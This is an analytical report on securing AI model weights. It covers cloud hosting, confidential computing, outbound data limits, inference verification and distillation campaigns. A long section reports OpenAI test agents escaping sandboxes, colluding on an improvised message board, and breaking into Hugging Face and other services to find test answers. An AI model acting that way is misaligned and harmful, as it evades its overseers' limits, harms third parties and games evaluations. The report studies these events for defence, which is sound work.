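The online forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the company hosting them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies. The post interprets that promise as covering spies who work for Anthropic's own cloud providers, and concludes that Anthropic probably couldn't keep it.

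The first step of the argument is sound, at least for weights that the host's staff could read. The conclusion is less certain, because it depends on how to interpret Anthropic's promise, which the author admits is slightly ambiguous, and on a judgement about how strong the defences probably are rather than evidence of a breach. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic and would lose money if its models leaked. That makes their management less likely to order a theft, but it would not deter a technician paid by someone else.

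RAND's security levels limit how companies can host weights in the cloud. At SL3, the weights should not share a machine with other organisations' work, and no outside service should have access to them. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the isolation that SL4 requires, though a more specialised service might. A company that wants to sell its model through several large clouds and also reach SL4 would therefore need a different service from the one most cloud customers buy.

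According to Anthropic's February report, its versions of Claude for national security agencies run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must connect from approved networks. These copies are probably among the better guarded, but Anthropic stated that it did not monitor how people used them. A developer that puts its model on a classified network gets the government's protection but can see much less of what happens there.

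In January 2025, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with Los Alamos. It planned to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories to share. It did not explain in the announcement how Los Alamos would guard the weights or how many of the laboratory's administrators could reach them. OpenAI's rules on staff access would protect only part of this system, and Los Alamos, which spent a decade learning to control its disks, would have to protect the rest.

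In *Security*, a talk published in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were "sometimes" still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that companies would probably stop this. Thiergart helps to lead a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are working on ways to reach SL5, and so has good contacts. However, Thiergart did not name any company or specify whether the weights belonged to leading models or to small experimental ones, and the remark is about eighteen months old. If the weights belonged to leading models, those companies had not met SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

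Anthropic expects the number of places that hold its weights to keep growing. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company warned that it was adding computing capacity at providers with uneven security. Each new site adds machines to check and administrators to trust.

### Hiding the weights from the people who run the machines

Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a chip needs the unencrypted weights to run the model, so the server has to decrypt them. An administrator with enough control over that server can then read them from memory.

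Confidential computing uses hardware to close this gap. The processor sets aside a sealed area that even the machine's administrator can't look into. In a typical design, the hardware first produces a signed record of the software it is about to run. The AI company's systems compare this record with the software the company has approved and release the decryption key only if the two match. The sealed area then decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the answer.

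This can stop the cloud company's administrators from easily copying a model. *CloakLM* explains that on recent Nvidia chips the sealed area shuts out both the cloud company and the software it uses to divide a machine among customers. The hardware also encrypts data moving between the main processor and the AI chips, which an eavesdropper might otherwise intercept.

There are still several ways around this protection. The weights sit unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would slow the model too much. Access controls keep other software out of that memory, but someone who physically probes the chip may be able to bypass them. RAND noted the same weakness in 2024 and wanted sealed areas that could withstand physical attacks. A large model also runs on many chips at once, so the protection fails if even one machine lacks it.

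Insiders at the AI company pose a harder problem. The sealed area runs any code the company has approved, so the hardware won't stop approved code from sending out the weights. RAND therefore calls for code that can return only the model's answers, with an audit before anyone signs it. Confidential computing makes a dishonest cloud administrator much less dangerous, but it makes security depend more on the engineers who write, review and sign the code. It also doesn't stop a customer from collecting the model's answers.

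RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a sensible next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. Two years later, *CloakLM* reported that confidential computing typically added 10 to 20 per cent to a model's response time, and that most inference still ran without it. The paper gives no survey to support the second claim, and its researchers had some reason to stress the gaps in existing protection because they were proposing a software defence. But the delay is a plausible reason for companies not to use confidential computing, since customers notice slow answers and can't see how well a company guards its weights.

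### What the companies promise and what they report

Anthropic has published more detail about its controls than most developers, so the gap between plans and practice is easiest to see there. Its safety policy log includes non-binding plans from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). The company intended to replace permanent high-level access to weights with temporary access, which would require staff to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would have tools that did not expose the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weight files that would raise an alarm if anyone accessed them.

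Anthropic has put some of these plans into practice. In May 2025 it listed two-person authorisation and limits on outbound data among its security improvements. Its February 2026 report describes ten controls as part of its programme. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights. Only approved company devices can log in to the systems that hold them, and only approved software can run on employees' computers. People with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the systems reject sensitive commands from outside approved network locations.

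Several of these controls would have hindered the thieves in earlier cases. Snowden used colleagues' login details, but a borrowed password would not be enough on a system that also requires a hardware key and an approved device. The session cookies stolen in the Citrix Bleed attacks would be much less useful if the server rejected commands from an intruder's own computer. An intruder who had taken over an engineer's approved laptop would be harder to stop. RAND's SL2 benchmark suggests requiring the hardware key again after about 60 seconds. Anthropic's limit is an hour, which gives an intruder far longer to use an open session.

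The list leaves out some of what RAND considers most important. It does not give the number of people who can access the weights, so outsiders cannot compare that number with RAND's caps. It also does not mention the research tools that Anthropic planned in 2024. Anthropic may well have built them, since the list covers only "notable" controls, but readers cannot tell whether a typical researcher works through a restricted interface or can still open the weights after a colleague approves.

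A more serious limit, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that it designed these protections against most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders", and does not claim that they stop sophisticated insiders. The February report defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has permanent access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition depends on access, whatever the person's skill at theft, so it includes the employees best placed to take the weights.

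Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion that month, shortly before it began applying the standard to a new model. A critic could say that Anthropic lowered the standard just before it had to meet it. A more charitable view is that Anthropic corrected a promise it could not keep, which at least gave outsiders a more accurate account of the risk. Either way, the stated protection falls between SL2, which does not cover insiders, and SL3, which is supposed to stop them.

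*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on the rewritten policy of February 2026, reports that Anthropic sets a higher target, SL4, for the whole industry and recommends that developers guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it worries about falling behind less careful rivals. Anthropic has therefore not promised to reach SL4 alone.

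In announcing the change, Anthropic also cited RAND's view that strong protection against states was "currently not possible", according to learn-anthropic.pages.dev. RAND was describing SL5, which has to withstand the few operations that the most capable states care about most. SL4 has to withstand those states' more routine operations, and RAND expected it to have high costs but did not call it impossible. The quotation is therefore a good reason not to promise SL5 but a weaker reason not to commit to SL4.

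The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with certain weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. The company said its own adoption of these measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

OpenAI has published less that can be compared with RAND's levels. It reported in June 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to the storage holding its research weights. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed in its 2025 risk framework that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief not working for a state from stealing its key model information.

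Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025, based on conversations with the industry, that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. This is consistent with Anthropic's August 2026 report that no leading developer, including itself, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that keeping the same standard was no longer good enough, because the theft of Anthropic's strongest internal model would be "extremely bad".

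Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report lists ten weight controls but blacks out caveats on six without identifying which six. In February, only one of the ten, approval by a second employee, carried a notice of redaction. Anthropic has a fair reason for secrecy, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it means the public can learn that a control exists without learning how often staff can bypass it.

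A researcher from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. There appears to be no comparable public test of the controls on weights. thezvi also noted that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

A public test of AI companies' weight controls might well find gaps, as auditors did at Los Alamos and the NSA, though the companies may have fewer. Still, a company's own list of controls is better evidence of what it is trying to do than of whether it would stop an engineer who tried to take the weights.

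### What the law requires

California and the European Union both regulate the security of weights, but neither makes companies reach a particular RAND level.

California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or its own people. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers have a lot of freedom over what goes in their frameworks, so following a modest plan is legally safer than breaking an ambitious one.

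The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Weight theft counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a leading model and used it for research, the developer might not have to report the theft to California under this part of the law. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule in a draft legislative framework, which counts unauthorised removal of weights as a critical incident even if no one is hurt.

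The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the buildings and machines that hold them. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign it must name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

Many of the code's detailed measures resemble RAND's. Under the code, companies should keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, limit the number of people who can reach the weights through less restricted interfaces, and use confidential computing. They may use other measures that protect the weights equally well. The register would be particularly useful for a model spread across several clouds, because an auditor could compare it with what is on the machines.

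It is less clear how the EU will treat a company whose protections don't cover the staff with the most access. Anthropic has signed the code, which covers insiders, but under its own standard it claims to stop only unsophisticated insiders. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, would have to decide whether that is adequate when no leading developer claims to do better.

The code has stricter reporting rules than California's law. A signatory must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The five days start when the company learns of the breach, so a developer could still report on time even if it took as long to notice a theft as Google or TSMC did.

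## Anthropic's limit on outbound data, and agents that need outbound access

In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the parts of its network that hold model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls this limit preliminary and more experimental than the other new controls, many of which were already standard at security-conscious companies.

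Anthropic introduced the limit with Claude Opus 4, its first model released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is Anthropic's standard for models that might help people with a basic scientific education make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is not the same as RAND's SL3.

### Why size helps the defender

Many of the controls that failed at Los Alamos, the NSA and Google depended on knowing who someone was and whether they had a good reason to open or copy a file. An outbound limit only needs to measure how much data is leaving. Anthropic explained that its systems can block the traffic if the volume looks unusual.

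A volume limit protects weights much better than documents because weights are so much larger. With a hypothetical cap of one megabyte per second, the five megabytes of text estimated earlier for the 2006 Los Alamos theft would get through in five seconds. A one-terabyte weights file is 200,000 times larger and would take nearly 12 days. Without the cap, a 10-gigabit connection could carry the same file in under 14 minutes. A thief can reduce the delay by shrinking the weights before sending them.

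The "video camera" limit at Los Alamos worked similarly but applied only to people at terminals. A cap at the edge of the network can also slow an administrator, or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer while it is under way. Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's uploads, so a 12-day delay would have made little difference there. Anthropic found that introducing the limit also improved detection, because its staff first had to learn how data was leaving its systems. A security team needs to know what normal traffic looks like to recognise an abnormal transfer and to choose a cap that doesn't disrupt everyday work.

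Anthropic expects to lower the cap over time, until even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of the company would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being noticed. It may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, which is one of RAND's options for SL5, and it regards the outbound limit as preparation for that.

### Which thieves Anthropic had in mind

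ASL-3 covers criminal gangs, terrorist groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted attacks. It excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state.

Among insiders, it covers only those who don't have and can't request access to the systems that process weights, which might include someone in the finance department. It doesn't cover an engineer who loads weights onto servers.

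A cap slows all of these people equally, because it limits volume regardless of who sends the data, but some of them may be able to get around it. Anthropic sells its models through several cloud companies, so somebody must have permission to send new weights to those companies' data centres, which presumably requires an exemption from any low cap. An engineer with that permission would have the same kind of cover as Edward Snowden, and Anthropic's rule that a second employee must approve access would then matter more than the cap.

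Whoever administers the limit might be able to raise it. RAND's SL4 would make this harder by having hardware enforce the most important limits.

Outsiders can't tell how well Anthropic's limit works. In 2025 the company did not say how large the cap was, and there appears to have been no published figure or independent test since. It acknowledged at the time that it still had to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its security controls in general. Because of redactions, its August 2026 risk report doesn't show how many remain.

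### A popular service has to send data out

A company can set a very low cap on outbound data for a storage server that rarely sends anything out, but not for the servers that answer customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) notes that AI companies often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day in normal operation is sending as much data each day as a one-terabyte weights file contains.

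An intruder who controlled an inference server could try to disguise stolen data as answers to customers. A volume limit would miss this if the total amount of data sent stayed normal, and software that looks for odd text would catch only a clumsy attempt. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, therefore propose checking whether the model would have produced the answers that the server sent.

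The check is possible because the server's random choices can be reproduced. The server chooses each token from the model's probabilities using a random number, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the weights, the question and the seed can work out which token the server should have chosen.

In the proposed system, the server that serves customers logs every question and answer with its seed. A separate verification server picks some of these at random and checks them with a trusted copy of the model. It runs the recorded question and answer through the model in one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position, and compares each recorded token with the one the seed should have produced. It does this instead of generating a new answer because a single different token would change the rest of the text.

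The two do not always match, even on an honest server. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they handle at once, which occasionally changes the token chosen. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens were close enough for rounding to matter. The verification server therefore scores each token by how likely an honest server was to choose it, and security staff investigate when too many scores are low.

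An intruder then has to choose between sending data quickly, which the check should detect, and making changes small enough to pass as rounding errors. Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much data the second option could leak by counting the tokens that would pass the check at each position. Where only one token would pass, the intruder can't change it without risking an alarm.

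They tested the method on four freely available models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, an intruder could have used less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information to smuggle out data undetected, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. That would slow a theft at least 200-fold. For the service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte file would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the developer might have released a better model, making the stolen one less valuable.

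The check should take much less compute than running the service. Reading a finished answer in one pass uses the chips three to five times more efficiently than writing it token by token, and the company needs to check only a small sample. If an intruder had altered 1 per cent of answers, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99^460, or about 1 per cent. Honest answers also trigger some alarms, so staff would want more than one example. A 99 per cent chance of including at least 100 altered answers would require a sample of 12,460, which is still just 0.0025 per cent of the roughly 500 million short answers that make up a terabyte.

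Leading models are probably much larger than the ones in these tests. Their developers also often use a shortcut in which a small model drafts text for the large one to accept or reject. Rinberg and colleagues explain how to extend the check to this shortcut but did not test that extension in their main experiments. It is also unclear how much an intruder could gain by choosing questions for which many different tokens would pass the check.

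### The checker needs guarding too

The 200-fold slowdown holds even if the intruder completely controls the inference server and works with an outside accomplice who poses as a customer. But it assumes that the verification server and its software are uncompromised, that the logs are complete and can't be secretly altered, and that the intruder can't predict which answers will be checked or influence the seeds. If any of these assumptions fails, stolen data could leave in answers that the verification server doesn't check or wrongly passes.

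These are mostly assumptions about administrators. Anyone who runs the verification server could abuse it in the ways Douglas feared at Los Alamos, and the server needs its own copy of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having independent teams run several such servers, protecting the checks with confidential computing, and letting almost nothing except the verdict leave each server. A verdict contains so little data that this outbound limit can be very strict.

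Their scheme covers only data that leaves in the model's answers. They exclude uploads from a developer's laptop, physical theft of a server or disk, and side channels (unintended signals such as a computer's timing or power use). They also write that the scheme can't protect weights on its own. It would not have caught Ding, who used his work laptop, or the customer's employee who leaked Mistral's model.

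### Agents and the need to reach outside

So far the outgoing data has been text for customers. An AI agent is a model that can also take actions, such as running programs or opening web pages, to complete a task. An agent repairing software may have to download other people's code and upload its own. The developer can't block all outside connections without preventing this work, but allowing them makes the agent's traffic much harder to predict than a chatbot's.

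Rinberg and colleagues' check does not solve this problem. It can show that an answer came from the real model, but the real model may itself send a file somewhere it shouldn't. They acknowledge that the scheme does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping agents away from the weights. For some training and testing, OpenAI has agents act inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The sandbox only carries out the actions that the model chooses, so it doesn't need to hold any weights. A company could then allow limited outside access from the sandbox and almost none from the weight store, as long as agents can't move between them.

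In July 2026, agents broke out of OpenAI's sandboxes during a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was responsible for most of the activity. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but OpenAI had given them access to an internal service for installing software. That service could reach the internet, and the agents found flaws in it that let them do the same.

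The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents were supposed to be working separately, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR.

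### What the agents reached

Some agents guessed that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI reported that these agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and took passwords and keys for several of the site's internal systems. They also downloaded four private collections of source code and some private data, including two files (16 and 731 megabytes) related to a similar test.

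Along the way, the agents entered four accounts on four services run by other companies, using passwords or keys left exposed online, according to OpenAI (2026). The timing of OpenAI's and Modal's statements suggests that one of the accounts belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that the customer had set up an environment where anyone on the internet could run code, and that Modal's own platform "wasn't compromised", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

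Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. By OpenAI's count, they read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets there.

An outbound limit at OpenAI would have done little to protect Hugging Face. To break in, the agents mainly had to send commands, which are tiny, and the limit would not have counted the 731-megabyte file because it was coming into OpenAI's network. An outbound limit at Hugging Face would have counted the file, but at one megabyte per second the transfer would still have taken only about 12 minutes. Volume limits suit weights because weights are huge, but most of what the agents were trying to get was small.

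OpenAI has not reported that the agents reached or copied any model weights, its own or anyone else's. It says they took code, data and login details from Hugging Face. But it has not explicitly ruled out access to weights, and some of the agents had administrator access inside its research network. OpenAI mentions weights only when describing the clean-up, in which it shut down and encrypted the research model, moved the affected versions to restricted storage, and removed the copies from their original research locations. The agents' known aim was to pass a test, which did not obviously require weights, but a person with the same access might have looked for them.

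### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening before the agents entered Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on the internal software service |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet; around this time an internal team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
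| 5 July | OpenAI finds signs of an intruder with administrator control of the service and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

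On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alarm that ended the test. OpenAI had alarms in that time, but the staff who saw the early signs did not tell the incident responders how significant those signs were. Google made a similar mistake when it questioned Ding and closed the case without searching his older records.

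The hypothetical cap of one megabyte per second would let out more than four terabytes in eight weeks. The agents did not have continuous internet access, and nothing public suggests that they had a path to the weights. A thief with continuous access and a path to the weights, however, could have taken a leading model in that time despite the cap.

The cap looks much more useful over the final hours. An outbound limit can make up for a response that takes hours, but not for one that takes months. The last alarm sounded at 12:03 on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 secrets and took full control of one of OpenAI's servers. At one megabyte per second, a thief could have sent out about 20 gigabytes in those five and a half hours, or a fiftieth of a one-terabyte file. Over an uncapped 10-gigabit connection, the whole file could have gone out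 before anyone had read the first reports.

Outsiders have since found incidents that OpenAI had missed or not disclosed. *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and tested the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed that day's events, but other researchers thought the activity went further than OpenAI had described. They found no evidence that this earlier attempt succeeded.

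Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned its agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, worked it out. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that OpenAI models asked to look up public data had broken into the live systems and taken records that were not public.

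These discoveries make it harder to accept OpenAI's silence about weights as proof that no agent reached them, though they are not evidence of a theft. Outsiders could find the other incidents because the agents had left traces on other organisations' systems, whereas an agent that copied weights from one OpenAI server to another would leave traces only at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first cut off all outside access from the affected sandboxes and removed the software service from them. Since then it has allowed connections only to a short list of approved destinations. The riskiest work gets no internet access, even indirectly, though some of it may use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Two separate layers of network controls enforce these rules, so a flaw in one should not be enough to let an agent out.

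OpenAI also began checking for unusual data volumes on the connections it still allows. This resembles the alarm in Anthropic's system, although OpenAI has not announced a fixed cap. It promised tighter control over access to model weights but gave no details.

Other changes deal with the slow response. Automated monitors now read the reasoning that models write out as they work, and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a good reason to let the test continue.

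OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the result does not show how well the monitors would detect a different kind of misbehaviour.

The new restrictions also slow OpenAI's research. The company paused some training of the models it planned to release, moved staff to security work, and let other projects resume only gradually. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

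## Distillation campaigns that copied models through their answers, 2024 to 2026

Even a company whose weights are perfectly secure must send its model's answers to paying customers. A rival that collects enough of these answers can use them to train its own model. Between 2024 and 2026, American AI companies and then the US government accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale.

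### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. For example, a shop might take 20 per cent off a £50 coat and then another 10 per cent off the new price. The student adds the two percentages and gives the price as £35. In the teacher's answer, the first discount leaves £40, and 10 per cent of £40 is £4, so the coat costs £36. The developer then adjusts the student's weights slightly to make each word of the teacher's answer more likely. After training on thousands of questions and answers about coats, train fares and loans, the student can also solve problems that were not in the training data.

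The comparison with thin clients doesn't hold for distillation, because each answer a model gives also carries some information about the ability that produced it. For example, 1,000 worked answers about discounts can help a student with the next problem. A thief who photographs 1,000 pages on a thin client still doesn't have page 1,001, because the screen reveals only the records on it.

The size of the weights does not protect a model from this kind of copying either. At the two kilobytes per answer assumed earlier, 16 million answers come to about 32 gigabytes, or 3 per cent of a one-terabyte weights file. An outbound limit would not stop the answers, because they are the product the company normally sends to customers.

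Distillation has many legitimate uses. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner heads a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. AI companies mainly object to distillation of their models by competitors, which their terms of service restrict.

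### Recovering the weights themselves

A student model behaves like its teacher but has its own weights, often in a different number and arrangement. Academic researchers have also tried to work out a model's actual weights from its answers, which is harder.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed that outsiders could copy some of the simple models that companies then offered online. The services returned a precise confidence score with each answer, and the models had so few parameters that an attacker with enough scores could calculate them almost exactly. Copying a model for recognising handwritten digits on Amazon's service took 650 requests and just over a minute. Leaving out the scores made copying harder but did not prevent it.

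Large language models have billions of weights in many layers, and researchers have recovered only a small part of them. In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two of its smallest models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in fees. They estimated that extracting the last layer of the much more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000, but they did not extract it.

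The last layer turns the model's internal calculations into a score for every possible token, and it contains a tiny share of a big model's weights. Based on GPT-3's published dimensions, its last layer has 12,288 × 50,257 weights, or about 618 million, which is roughly 0.35 per cent of the model's 175 billion. The layers beneath are much harder to recover because their effects on the answer are mixed together. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder to use.

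A competitor may not care about the exact weights, however, if a student that behaves like the teacher is good enough to sell.

### Sixteen million exchanges, then many more

The first suspect was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its access restrictions.

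Anthropic made the first detailed accusation later that month. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get more than 16 million answers from Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of false accounts.

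The companies wanted Claude's help with reasoning, programming and using software tools. Besides collecting answers to imitate, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades to train its own model by trial and error. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese companies and reports much larger numbers.

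| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
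| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total |

The periods differ, so the table is a poor guide to which company distilled most intensively. The totals also include exchanges that were not simple question-and-answer pairs for training. Z.AI, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and returned the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Its customers were unknowingly sending private data to an American company.

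Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it has not released those records.

### The government's accusations and the replies

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memo alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, to distil American models. The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it committed the government to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate and develop good defensive practice, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare welcomed the speed of the response but was "underwhelmed" by these commitments.

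In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six companies of distilling American AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models. They also argued that DeepSeek's famously low training cost excluded what it spent acquiring data through distillation.

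The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they described the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", without alleging that Beijing directed them.

The companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and none of the six in the advisory answered The Next Web's questions. DeepSeek had addressed the earlier suspicion about R1 when the journal Nature published the research in September 2025. Its researchers told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though web pages in its training data contained some answers those models had written. The advisory contradicts this by listing R1 among the models that DeepSeek trained with distilled data.

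China's embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The charge of a double standard has some force, since American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over their own training data, but it does not address the allegations of false identities and stolen payment cards.

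American law makes a similar distinction. LawAI thinks a claim for trade secret theft is very unlikely to succeed if the campaigns happened as the companies describe them. Breaking a website's terms of service is not obviously theft either. Using false identities to get around access limits could be a stronger basis for a computer fraud case.

### How much ability the students gained

The number of exchanges shows how badly the companies wanted Claude's answers, but not how much the answers improved their models. Toner told senators in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that distillation was unlikely to be the sole "or even primary" reason they kept up with American ones. Toner thought their own innovations and other ways of acquiring secrets mattered at least as much. Anthropic had not yet reported the far larger campaigns of the summer, so this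 testimony may underestimate the role of distillation.

Officials and people close to the Chinese industry still disagreed in November about how much distillation had narrowed the gap between US and Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In July, US officials had accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model through distillation. Researchers saw no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

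Academic experiments offer some help because researchers publish their methods. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and described the results in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had mostly picked up its confident style. On tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that closely resembled their training examples.

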